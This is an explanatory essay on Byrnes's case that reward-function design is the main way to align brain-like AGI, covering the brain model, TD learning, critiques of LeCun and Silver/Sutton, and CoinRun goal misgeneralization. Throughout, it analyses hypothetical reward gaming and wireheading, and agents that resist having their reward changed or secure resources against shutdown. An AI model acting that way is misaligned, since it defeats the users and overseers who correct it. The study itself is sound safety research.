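# Hand-designed reward functions as the main way to align a brain-like AGI

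## What is a brain-like AGI, and what does its reward function do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI would be an AGI that learns, plans and acquires motives by the same principles as the human brain, but runs on silicon chips.

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to how well things are going at each moment. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, claims that the human brain contains something like a reward function and that every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, comes directly or indirectly from it. He makes this claim in the preprint of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays first published in 2022. The brain's version scores pain low and, in a hungry animal, food high. Psychologists call these preferences innate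 drives. The source code of an AGI that copied this design would have a slot for a reward function, and the programmer could write anything in it. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, describes this slot as a very small part of the code with a very large effect on what the system does.

It is unclear whether anyone will build such a machine. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get most of their abilities by learning to predict human text instead. Byrnes doubts that they will lead to general intelligence, but many AI researchers disagree. A researcher who reviewed his theory sympathetically in the magazine Asterisk concedes that it has little relevance to AI safety if those researchers are right. Byrnes forecasts a superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later.

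### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through experience. He calls the parts that do this the learning subsystem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), he includes the whole cortex (with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum in a broad sense, and the cerebellum. Cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%, so he puts the total at over 90%. He lowered this figure from 96% in 2024, after deciding that the thalamus and the pallidum did not clearly belong.

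Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the old "blank slate". Byrnes thinks the genes fix the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and how fast each region learns at each age, but not its content. Similarly, an artificial neural network with random starting weights has a carefully chosen architecture but cannot recognise a cat before training.

The remaining tenth or less, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes, in *Two subsystems* (2022), compares it to the dull part of a company's tax software that has a separate rule for California. When food is short, for example, one of its rules might produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduce fertility and growth. The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other teaching signals. Squirrels and humans have roughly similar learning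 machinery. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. In an AGI, human-written code would take the steering subsystem's place.

The split explains why mammals process vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. A mouse flees from a dark shape that expands overhead, because such a shape is often a diving bird. Byrnes argues that genes could not wire this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent "expanding dark shape". The reflex therefore needs its own crude detector. Anyone who writes reward code for concepts that a machine has yet to learn faces the same problem.

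Some evidence for the split comes from outside Byrnes's work. The Asterisk reviewer cites a 2023 *Nature* paper on mice by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain more than their share of the brain's different kinds of cell. This pattern is what one would expect if evolution put its special-purpose rules in those regions. The count does not test the more contested half of the claim, that the cortex starts out empty.

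### Once round the loop

Suppose someone at a desk thinks of walking to the bakery for cake. The cortex produces this thought. Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, whether perceiving, remembering or planning. Copies of this activity reach the thought assessors, which are learned predictors that he expects to find mainly in the striatum. He guesses there are hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps, tears or fleeing a predator. An especially important one predicts valence, which is how good or bad the thought is overall, and acts as the value function does in reinforcement learning.

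The assessors' outputs together form what Byrnes calls a scorecard, a fixed list of predictions such as "sweet taste likely soon". The steering subsystem can respond to these predictions but not to the thought itself, because evolution fixed its circuits long before there were bakeries. It combines the scorecard with its own readings of hunger, pain and taste, and sends back hormones, reflexes and a final valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and starts to move the muscles, but if it is low, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.

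Byrnes imagines a small fish swimming home to its cave through a kelp forest. At a fork, for perhaps a quarter of a second, the idea of turning toward the reef replaces the idea of going to the cave. The fish's brain rates the new idea worse, so the first idea returns and the fish swims on, twitching at most. He thinks human deliberation is a more elaborate version of this process, in which thoughts come one after another and the brain keeps or drops each one based on its rating.

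After the person eats the cake, the steering subsystem's circuits detect sugar, and each assessor adjusts its connections to predict the signal better next time. A process called credit assignment determines which parts of the earlier thought gain or lose value. If the cake was stale, the person may find that bakery, or cake in general, less appealing.

The Asterisk reviewer calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites evidence from fruit flies. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each feeding its own compartment of a learning centre called the mushroom body. So at least one brain trains many predictors in parallel with different signals, though this falls far short of showing that the human striatum contains hundreds of assessors.

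### Rewards correct, values choose

Engineers have a standard formula for learning of this kind, the temporal-difference rule, and Byrnes regards the brain's longer-range predictions as a close relative of it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent's current situation is s, and V(s) is its current estimate of how much reward will follow from there. The agent moves to a new situation s′ and collects a reward r on the way, which may be zero. V(s′) is its estimate for the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent now has reason to expect minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent adds to its old estimate, and the arrow means "becomes".

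Take an agent that has never seen a bakery, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Its path leads from the doorway to a plate of cake, and eating the cake earns a reward of 10. All values start at zero. On the first visit nothing happens to the doorway's value, because the plate is still worth nothing when the agent reaches it. Then the agent eats, and the value of the plate becomes 0 + 0.5 × [10 + 0 − 0] = 5. On the second visit the step from doorway to plate pays no reward, but the plate now has a value:

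V(doorway) ← 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25

The doorway has become attractive although the reward function has never given any reward there. Over many visits, the plate's value approaches 10 and the doorway's approaches 9. In this way, rewards for a few simple things can produce many learned likes and dislikes. The update rule is also one of the firmer links between AI and neuroscience, since some dopamine neurons respond much as the bracketed error term would.

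Suppose that after the second visit the programmer decides cake is bad and changes the reward for eating it from 10 to −10. The agent's next decision does not change. The doorway's value is still 2.25 and the plate's is still 7.5, so the agent walks in. Passing the doorway even raises the doorway's value to 4.5. The new code has no effect until the agent eats, when the plate's value drops to −1.25. An agent with a world-model, a learned store of knowledge about what leads to what, does not have to wait for that drop to reach the doorway's value, because it can imagine the plate from the street and look up the plate's value directly. But that value still comes from past rewards. The agent chooses plans using its value function, and the reward function corrects the value function afterward.

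Byrnes's model of the brain is a little more complicated than the textbook rule, because his steering subsystem can either pass the learned valence through unchanged or override it. For example, an animal short of salt may meet a cue that it has learned to rate as unpleasant, while another assessor predicts a salty taste. The hardwired circuits, which also detect the shortage, can then overrule the bad rating before the animal tastes anything. Fixed code can therefore intervene in a decision as it happens, at least for the things on the scorecard. In his account, learned value still guides most plans in adult life.

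### Some terms for failure

Because an agent's learned values can differ from its reward function, AI safety researchers distinguish two alignment problems. Outer alignment means that the reward function gives high scores to what the designer wants. A designer who wants a well-nourished agent but rewards sweetness has failed at this. Inner alignment means that the trained model matches the objective used to train it, as Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020. For a brain-like AGI, that means the learned values agree with the reward function, even in situations the agent has never met. An agent that has learned to value bakery doorways, and seeks out one that leads only to a closed shop, has a small inner misalignment until its values are next corrected. Byrnes considers both kinds of failure real problems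 for brain-like AGI.

Under Goodhart's law, a good indicator of a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once people or machines optimize hard for the indicator. Byrnes's example in *Two subsystems* is an AI with a drive to raise a bank balance. He expects this to work well while the AI is weak, and to fail once it is competent enough to think of borrowing the money or hacking the bank. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he adds that there is no principled line between a loophole and a clever solution that the designer failed to foresee. Designers want the AI to find clever solutions, but a search that finds them will also find loopholes.

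Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means. Money, allies and not being switched off help with almost any long project, from curing a disease to cornering a market. Byrnes does not think this tendency is inevitable. He links it to consequentialist preferences, which are preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, when newly gained power has had time to be useful. He also thinks an AGI without any such preferences would get little done and lose out to a competitor's less cautious system.

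### Does the cortex start out empty?

Much of the argument for taking special care over reward code relies on learning from scratch, which neuroscientists disagree about. Byrnes finds that most have never considered the question in those terms. The best-known classification of their views is his own, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, where he infers several people's positions from their other views.

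Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins on his side. O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has endorsed in an interview the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* separates a learning "new brain" from an instinctive "old brain". Hawkins concludes that AGI poses no catastrophic risk, since a cortex by itself has no goals, but Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. The closest match Byrnes has found to his own view is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into hard-wired and soft-wired domains along nearly the same boundary.

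Defenders of evolved modularity, among them Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, disagree with Byrnes. They hold that natural selection equipped the mind with specialised modules for particular tasks. Byrnes expects Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a kind of probabilistic program to side with them. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also reject his view. They accept the comparison between cortex and neural network, but think the network starts with useful weights.

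If the cortex starts out useless, everything useful that a newborn does must come from elsewhere, so studying newborns should test the idea. Byrnes cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He acknowledges that this literature is easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and a three-month-old has had some four million waking seconds to learn, so its abilities may not be innate.

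He gives more weight to an argument about wiring. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in a great many combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it is hard to see how it could specify each connection. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives the mixed signals must learn how to use them.

That seems strong for the cerebellum and weaker for the cortex. One commenter under the essay, who knows the experimental literature, objected that neighbouring cells in the sensory cortex have similar functions and form regular maps that recur in species that have evolved separately for 64 million years. The commenter also said that cells in the visual cortex still respond selectively to the orientation of edges in animals whose eyelids experimenters had kept shut from the start. Byrnes allows in the essay that learning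 could begin before birth, perhaps using waves of spontaneous activity in the retina as practice data. This may well be true, but if learning can start in the womb on signals that the body makes for itself, then useful cortical activity at birth no longer counts against the hypothesis, which becomes much harder to test.

Researchers also dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, in the sense of learning from reward as the temporal-difference rule describes. When asked about this under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes called it "definitely controversial" and attributed much of the disagreement to definitions. He agrees that the brain doesn't use the algorithms that AI researchers now publish as reinforcement learning, but he thinks it plainly qualifies if the term covers anything that obeys Thorndike's law of effect, the psychological finding that animals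 repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. He has argued the point with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh and supposes that dozens of other schools of thought have their own objections. The broad definition is easy to accept, but a designer needs to know how a given reward will change a given value, and the definition gives very little information about that.

### What the disputes mean for reward design

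Suppose the modularists are right and the cortex has an innate concept of, say, cheating, in a place the genes can specify. Evolution could then have wired a reward directly to that concept. Human morality would no longer be evidence that crude reward circuits can target concepts the brain learned for itself, and a designer who took the brain as a guide would want to build in some concepts first. That would make rewards for those concepts easier to write, but not rewards for concepts the machine had to learn on its own, such as Alzheimer's disease.

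Evolutionary pretraining would be a bigger problem for the plan to copy human social drives into a machine. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that people learn to drive quickly mostly because they have evolved vision, years of everyday experience, and roads that other people have redesigned for human drivers. The human reward function, the reader argued, explains little of the difference. Similarly, if people are kind partly because of the cortex's starting state, giving the human reward function to a learner that starts empty might produce something much less kind.

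However evolution set up the brain, the builders of an AGI could still choose to start from random weights, and the reward function would then have most of the influence Byrnes attributes to it. The commenter who raised the sealed eyelids came to a similar view, that a program learning from scratch might well end up in a state that works much like a brain, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. Byrnes thinks that modest amounts of innate content would change little. Discussing partly hardwired predictors in the comments on the fourth essay of the series, he judged that basically everything important in his argument would still hold.

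If the brain turned out to do nothing like reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference rule would still describe artificial agents built to follow it, and engineers would still have to write those agents' reward functions. But human compassion would no longer be evidence that a reward function can produce compassion, and the engineers would have no working example to copy.

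## Why would the reward function be the main place to shape its motives?

In 2026 Byrnes wrote that the choice of reward function is "by far our most important intervention point" in aligning a brain-like AGI. He begins by arguing that a trained agent keeps its knowledge in an unlabeled world-model that it built for itself. A programmer who opened it would find something like numbered patterns that predict other numbered patterns, with no sign of which one stands for "customer" or "harm", and so would have nowhere to type an instruction to care about customers. By contrast, the reward function is short, and people write it in an ordinary programming language before training starts.

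A small change to the reward function can also greatly change what an agent learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines training an agent like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself, on the game Reversi. If it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes superhuman at winning. If the programmer swaps only the two signs, it becomes superhuman at losing, which requires a different strategy because the opponent is also trying to lose.

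That is a thought experiment, but engineers have seen similar effects. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the driving game Gran Turismo. When the reward was mostly for progress round the track, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent, which let it make plenty of progress without risking a crash. It got better at overtaking after the team added a reward for passing. OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2 normally learned from a weighted sum of many game signals. When OpenAI rewarded it only for winning, training went about ten times slower and partly stalled midway.

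These cases are better evidence that small edits to the reward matter than that they give designers control. Swapping the signs in Reversi has a predictable result because winning is the only thing an agent can be good or bad at in that game. In a video game, it was fine for the Sony team to discover the tailgating by watching the agent, then edit the reward and train again.

Byrnes also thinks people neglect the reward function. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on it, and the rest is about how to maximize it. The reviewer in Asterisk agrees, dividing modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and calling only the training signals deeply underexplored. This neglect is a good reason to work on reward functions, but it is weaker evidence that they matter more than anything else, since textbooks may cover rewards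 briefly because rewards for games are easy to write.

### What builders would put in the slot

A few prominent researchers who expect AGI to come from agents of roughly this kind have said what should drive them.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a plan in 2022 for a machine that learns the way animals do. Instead of a reward function, it has an "intrinsic cost". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this as a hard-wired module that outputs a single number for the agent's immediate discomfort. A trainable critic predicts future discomfort, and the agent tries to keep the long-run total low. LeCun suggests that the module could include pain, hunger, curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and displeasure at human pain. He wants the module to be fixed, so that neither the agent nor anyone else can alter it and cause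 the agent's behaviour to drift.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) replies that several of these drives work against human control. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Leaving out hunger and pain would not help much, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and an ordinary useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive to gain resources and avoid interference.

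LeCun describes the social drives in a few phrases, without the code or specification an engineer would need, so Byrnes guesses how they might work. In his version, people would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is joyful or in pain. Programmers would train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it inside the intrinsic cost. This agent might get an excellent score in a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking it for the heroin. The frozen network would also have to score scenes unlike any the raters saw. Because the agent searches for plans that score well, it would tend to find scenes that the network overrates, such as doctored films of happy people. Byrnes admits that LeCun may have meant something else.

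David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, propose a more flexible approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience over months or years. Today a human rater often judges an AI's answer before anyone has seen its consequences, so the AI cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather use "grounded" rewards, which measure outcomes such as exam results, heart rate, carbon dioxide levels, or a user's report that a cake was tasty.

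A user might ask such an agent to improve her fitness. A neural network would then choose which signals to reward, perhaps her sleep, heart rate and daily steps. Byrnes reads the proposal as something like this, with 100 signals:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each x is a measured signal and each w is the weight that the network currently gives it. The agent learns to maximize r, while the user's feedback slowly changes the weights. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation and think it means many mistakes can be corrected. In their example, if an agent started to make far too many paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward would change before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

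In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes calls the space of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". No method of choosing weights will help if every setting would lead a highly capable agent to do something terrible. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into reporting it. Gradual correction also requires an agent that doesn't resist it, but a good enough planner will foresee that people may change its reward and will plan how to get around this.

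The main question is whether every setting is that bad. Byrnes supports this claim with examples and an open challenge to write a reward function he can't find a way to game, but these don't prove it. A defender of Silver and Sutton could say that a young agent is too weak to coerce anyone, gets bad feedback when it tries, and may keep the resulting habits when it is stronger. That is possible, but Silver and Sutton don't argue for this account of how values form and last. They show that people could adjust the reward, but not that any adjustment would be good enough.

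Jeff Hawkins would leave most of the reward function empty, because he traces dangerous drives to the "old brain". Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. A machine meant to run a laboratory needs something that makes some lines of thought worth pursuing, and Byrnes's point about curiosity and solar cells applies to whatever that is. He considers the proposals from LeCun, from Silver and Sutton, and from Hawkins all doomed, but he gives these researchers credit for having one, since most others in the field have none.

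### Could something else do the job?

Developers can shape a large language model's behaviour by choosing what text it learns from. Byrnes argues that this method would be much less effective in a brain-like system. When "a" comes next in the training text, a language model learns to output "a" in that context, so training turns its observations directly into behaviour. But a person who watches someone else mainly gets better at predicting what they will do.

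Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer who learns that the queue leads to ice cream will join it if she wants ice cream. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what Ahmed is doing, especially if they admire him, and Byrnes attributes this pull to innate social drives. An agent that lacked those drives could learn everything about what people do and want without gaining any reason to go along with it. He adds that psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths empathy mostly taught them to fake it better.

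If Byrnes is right, a kind upbringing cannot make up for missing drives. But drives alone aren't enough either, since people with much the same innate drives have grown up to defend slavery and to fight it. Byrnes partly accepts this, warning that human social drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour in an AGI. It therefore seems wrong to rank drives above culture as causes of what a person values. The case for working on the reward function is more practical, because developers already have plenty of human culture to show an AGI, but nobody knows how to write the drives that would make it care.

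The training environment also matters in a narrower sense. In a video game, a programmer can often fix bad behaviour as easily by changing the level as by changing the score. But as Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world", and an agent that works there will meet situations that no designer prepared.

Changing the architecture is another way to shape an AGI's motives. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes's criticism of LeCun, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might deal with the problems Byrnes raises. Architecture can also change how much influence the reward code has. LeCun's intrinsic cost can score future states that the agent only imagines. If someone rewrote the cost of eating cake, such an agent could decide against the bakery at its next decision, while an agent that consults only learned values would first have to eat the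 cake. So the reward function may shape motives strongly in one architecture and weakly in another, and Byrnes's claim assumes architectural choices that somebody has to make before writing any reward code.

The most direct alternative to reward design is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If researchers could find an agent's concept of honesty and raise the value attached to it, they would have much less need for rewards to shape its motives. Silver and Sutton warn that agents may become harder to interpret as they move away from human data and human ways of thinking. But a reward function could also use what interpretability tools find, so better interpretability would not necessarily make reward design less important. Byrnes suspects that human innate drives do something similar, responding to a person's thoughts as well as to external events.

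### Letting a machine find the reward

Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that rewards are critical and concludes that people should stop writing them by hand. He appeals to Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight. He argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if an engineer has to write a new reward function for every new task.

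One alternative is to search for a reward function. Mathewson traces this idea to work from 2009 by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who treated the reward function as part of the agent. The agent cannot change it during its lifetime, but an outer loop can try different reward functions, let agents learn from them, score how each agent's life went, and keep the reward functions that did best. Natural selection produced hunger and pain in roughly this way.

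Someone still has to choose how the search scores reward functions. Mathewson raises this difficulty himself, and he expects the search to take a long time. For AGI there are further problems. The search must train an agent on a reward function to learn how it turns out, even if the reward function is terrible. The winning reward function might also be a large neural network that no one can read, and the programmer would then lose the short, legible code that made the reward function attractive.

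A second alternative is to learn the reward from people. Users often understand their own aims only implicitly and cannot write them down, so Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that the system learn its reward function by interacting with the user. But learned rewards have errors too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that both hand-written and learned rewards often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will get it for them. For example, someone might praise an assistant for saving money because she wants security. An agent that learns to value the money for its own sake will keep saving when spending would make her safer.

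Byrnes responds to both alternatives that a learning algorithm inside the reward code needs training data and an objective, which a person has to specify. He thinks using such an algorithm changes the form of specification gaming but doesn't eliminate it. Mathewson's position is fairly close, since he expects rewards to keep coming from humans and wants better ways to turn human judgments into signals. They disagree mainly about how much of the reward function people should write themselves.

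### What a reward cannot express

All of these proposals assume that some reward function would produce the behaviour the designer wants. The general form of this assumption is Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for exceptions in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They studied Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, not on earlier history. They defined a task as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, they proved that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

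This example has the same form as one of theirs. A nursing robot gives a patient one injection on Monday and another on Tuesday. It should use a different arm each day, but it may start with either. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for using the patient's left or right arm on Monday, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards for Tuesday. The two acceptable plans earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the two unacceptable plans earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Each pair of plans has the same total, L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so the programmer can't pick numbers that make both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting Tuesday's rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

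The reward code couldn't see which arm the robot used on Monday, and the programmer can solve this by recording it as part of Tuesday's situation. Abel and colleagues left aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because such rewards become much harder to learn from as the history grows. An AGI's reward code could keep some memory, just as the brain's steering subsystem keeps track of hunger, so this particular limit need not be serious.

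The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and tested 200 tasks for each measurement. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble anything people would want from a machine, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real designer would get stuck.

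Another of their results is more worrying for AGI. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having a single one that works in all of them. The designer therefore has to know where the agent will operate, but an AGI is meant to operate almost anywhere. Their efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward function whenever one exists also requires the designer to know the environment.

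Other critics object to putting everything into one number. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single-number reward can encode only goals that never involve incomparable or incommensurable options. It would poorly represent someone who refuses to trade a friendship for any sum of money. Silver, Sutton and others prefer maximizing one cumulative number as the more general approach, and regard methods that handle several objectives or risk aversion as solutions for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against that preference. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) spell out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it.

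None of this work settles what a brain-like AGI could come to value. Abel and colleagues prove theorems about which behaviour earns the most reward, and they explicitly ignore how reward affects learning. A brain-like agent acts on its learned values, which may differ from the reward function that trained them. On Byrnes's account, the brain sums up each thought in a single valence, yet some people have learned never to sell a friendship. A reward function might therefore produce motives that it cannot express, but a programmer could not find them by reading the code.

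## Does readable, editable reward code control what the agent comes to value?

A programmer can read a short reward function in an afternoon. To control an agent with it, the programmer also has to predict which values the agent will learn from the rewards, and be able to change those values by editing the code if the prediction is wrong. Someone could understand the code perfectly and still fail at both. A reward function assigns numbers to events, and the learning algorithm may associate an event's number with any of the event's many features.

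### A coin beside a wall

Imagine an agent in a simple game. A coin always lies against the right-hand wall, and the reward function pays 1 when the agent reaches the coin. The agent notices only whether a place has a coin and whether it has a wall, and it estimates the value of the place with two learned weights:

V = w_coin × coin + w_wall × wall

Here "coin" is 1 if the place has a coin and 0 if not, and "wall" works the same way. Both weights start at 0. After each visit, the agent adds a tenth of the error, r − V, to the weight of every feature present. This is the temporal-difference rule with a learning rate of 0.1 and no further reward expected after the coin.

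On the first visit the error is 1, so each weight rises to 0.1 and the value of the place rises to 0.2. On the second visit the error is 0.8, so each weight rises to 0.18. The error keeps shrinking by a fifth per visit, and both weights approach 0.5. The agent now predicts its reward almost perfectly. But if someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, the agent rates the coin and the bare wall at 0.5 each, so it prefers neither.

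The code rewards only coins, but the agent can't tell this from its experience. Coin and wall weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2 would all predict every past reward equally well. The weights ended up equal only because they started equal and changed at the same rate. If the wall's weight had changed three times as fast, perhaps because walls are big and easy to see, the wall would have ended up with 0.75 and the coin with 0.25.

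Early learning also affects what the agent can learn later. Suppose the agent had already found other prizes at right-hand walls, and came to the game with a wall weight of 0.8. Its first error would be only 0.2, so the wall's weight would rise to 0.9 and the coin's to only 0.1. If the wall already predicted the whole reward, the coin would gain nothing. Psychologists call this blocking: an animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that the experimenter adds later. So two agents with identical reward code and identical experiences from today onward could still differ greatly in how much they value coins.

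Byrnes calls this problem ambiguity in the reward signals. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he argues that it is especially severe for an AGI, because an AGI would be useful mainly for having new ideas, and the value function has no past rewards for a new idea. It can only match parts of the idea to older thoughts. His example is a penalty for lying, which fits the same reward history as a penalty for getting caught lying. A value function that likes reward signals themselves, and so favours wireheading, fits every possible reward history.

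Credit can also go to the wrong concept because the agent is mistaken about what happened. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will flinch at Jessa in future. Byrnes counts human superstitions as the same kind of failure. The agent may also not have the right concept yet. Early in training, an agent with no concept of a coin can at best assign the credit to something like a patch of yellow.

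Values can shift without any new reward. An agent that has learned to value doing what its supervisor wants may at first assume that those wishes are consistent, then learn that people want contradictory things at different times. Byrnes thinks it's not obvious what the old value would then refer to, and he worries that such a change could come years after deployment, when everyone has come to trust the system.

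### What happened in CoinRun

Real neural networks can do worse than the toy agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tried almost the same set-up in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

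They also examined the agent's critic, its value function, by showing it 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference to them, whereas the toy agent gave the coin half the credit.

In the next experiment, the end wall was permeable. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The reward was for coins, so a programmer who read the reward function could not have predicted that the critic would rate walls highly or that the agent would keep moving right.

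The mismatch between critic and behaviour may matter less for a brain-like AGI, which would use its value function to choose among plans. In CoinRun, the critic helped train the policy, but the policy chose the agent's moves without using the critic's output. The critic's own mistake is more worrying, because a brain-like AGI would also train its value function on past rewards.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in the reward code made colour more important than shape. In another maze, the agent got reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the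 agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

In CoinRun, at least, the problem was easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The toy example suggests why this works. The wall's weight falls by a tenth whenever the agent reaches a bare wall and gets nothing, and the coin's weight moves closer to 1 whenever the agent finds a coin in the open.

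But it is hard to know how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. The designer also has to know which two things to separate. This is easy for coins and walls but much harder for honesty and the appearance of honesty, because the supervisor would need examples of lies that the agent expects to get away with but the supervisor can detect.

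*CoinRun* (2023) later repeated the original training and found the same failure. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got a randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also reports that a method called concept extrapolation produced an agent that did go for the coin. This agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there. That would be useful if it worked more widely, because people wouldn't have to judge behaviour in each new situation. But the agent still had to see the new situations, and nobody can show an AGI the consequences of an invention it hasn't thought of.

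These are small networks in cartoon games, so they show that this failure can happen but don't tell us how common it would be in an AGI. A good world-model might help, because an agent that already understood coins and walls as separate objects would at least have the right candidates for credit. It would also have many more wrong candidates. I would expect the second effect to matter most for abstract goals, where

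 so many things tend to occur together.

### What the mathematics adds

Researchers have studied in more detail the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well. They call the reward function "partially identifiable" in such cases. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits would lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best.

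A less obvious harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, R′ is the new reward, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each situation, with 0 for situations that end the game. Ng and his co-authors proved that this change leaves the optimal behaviours the same in every environment.

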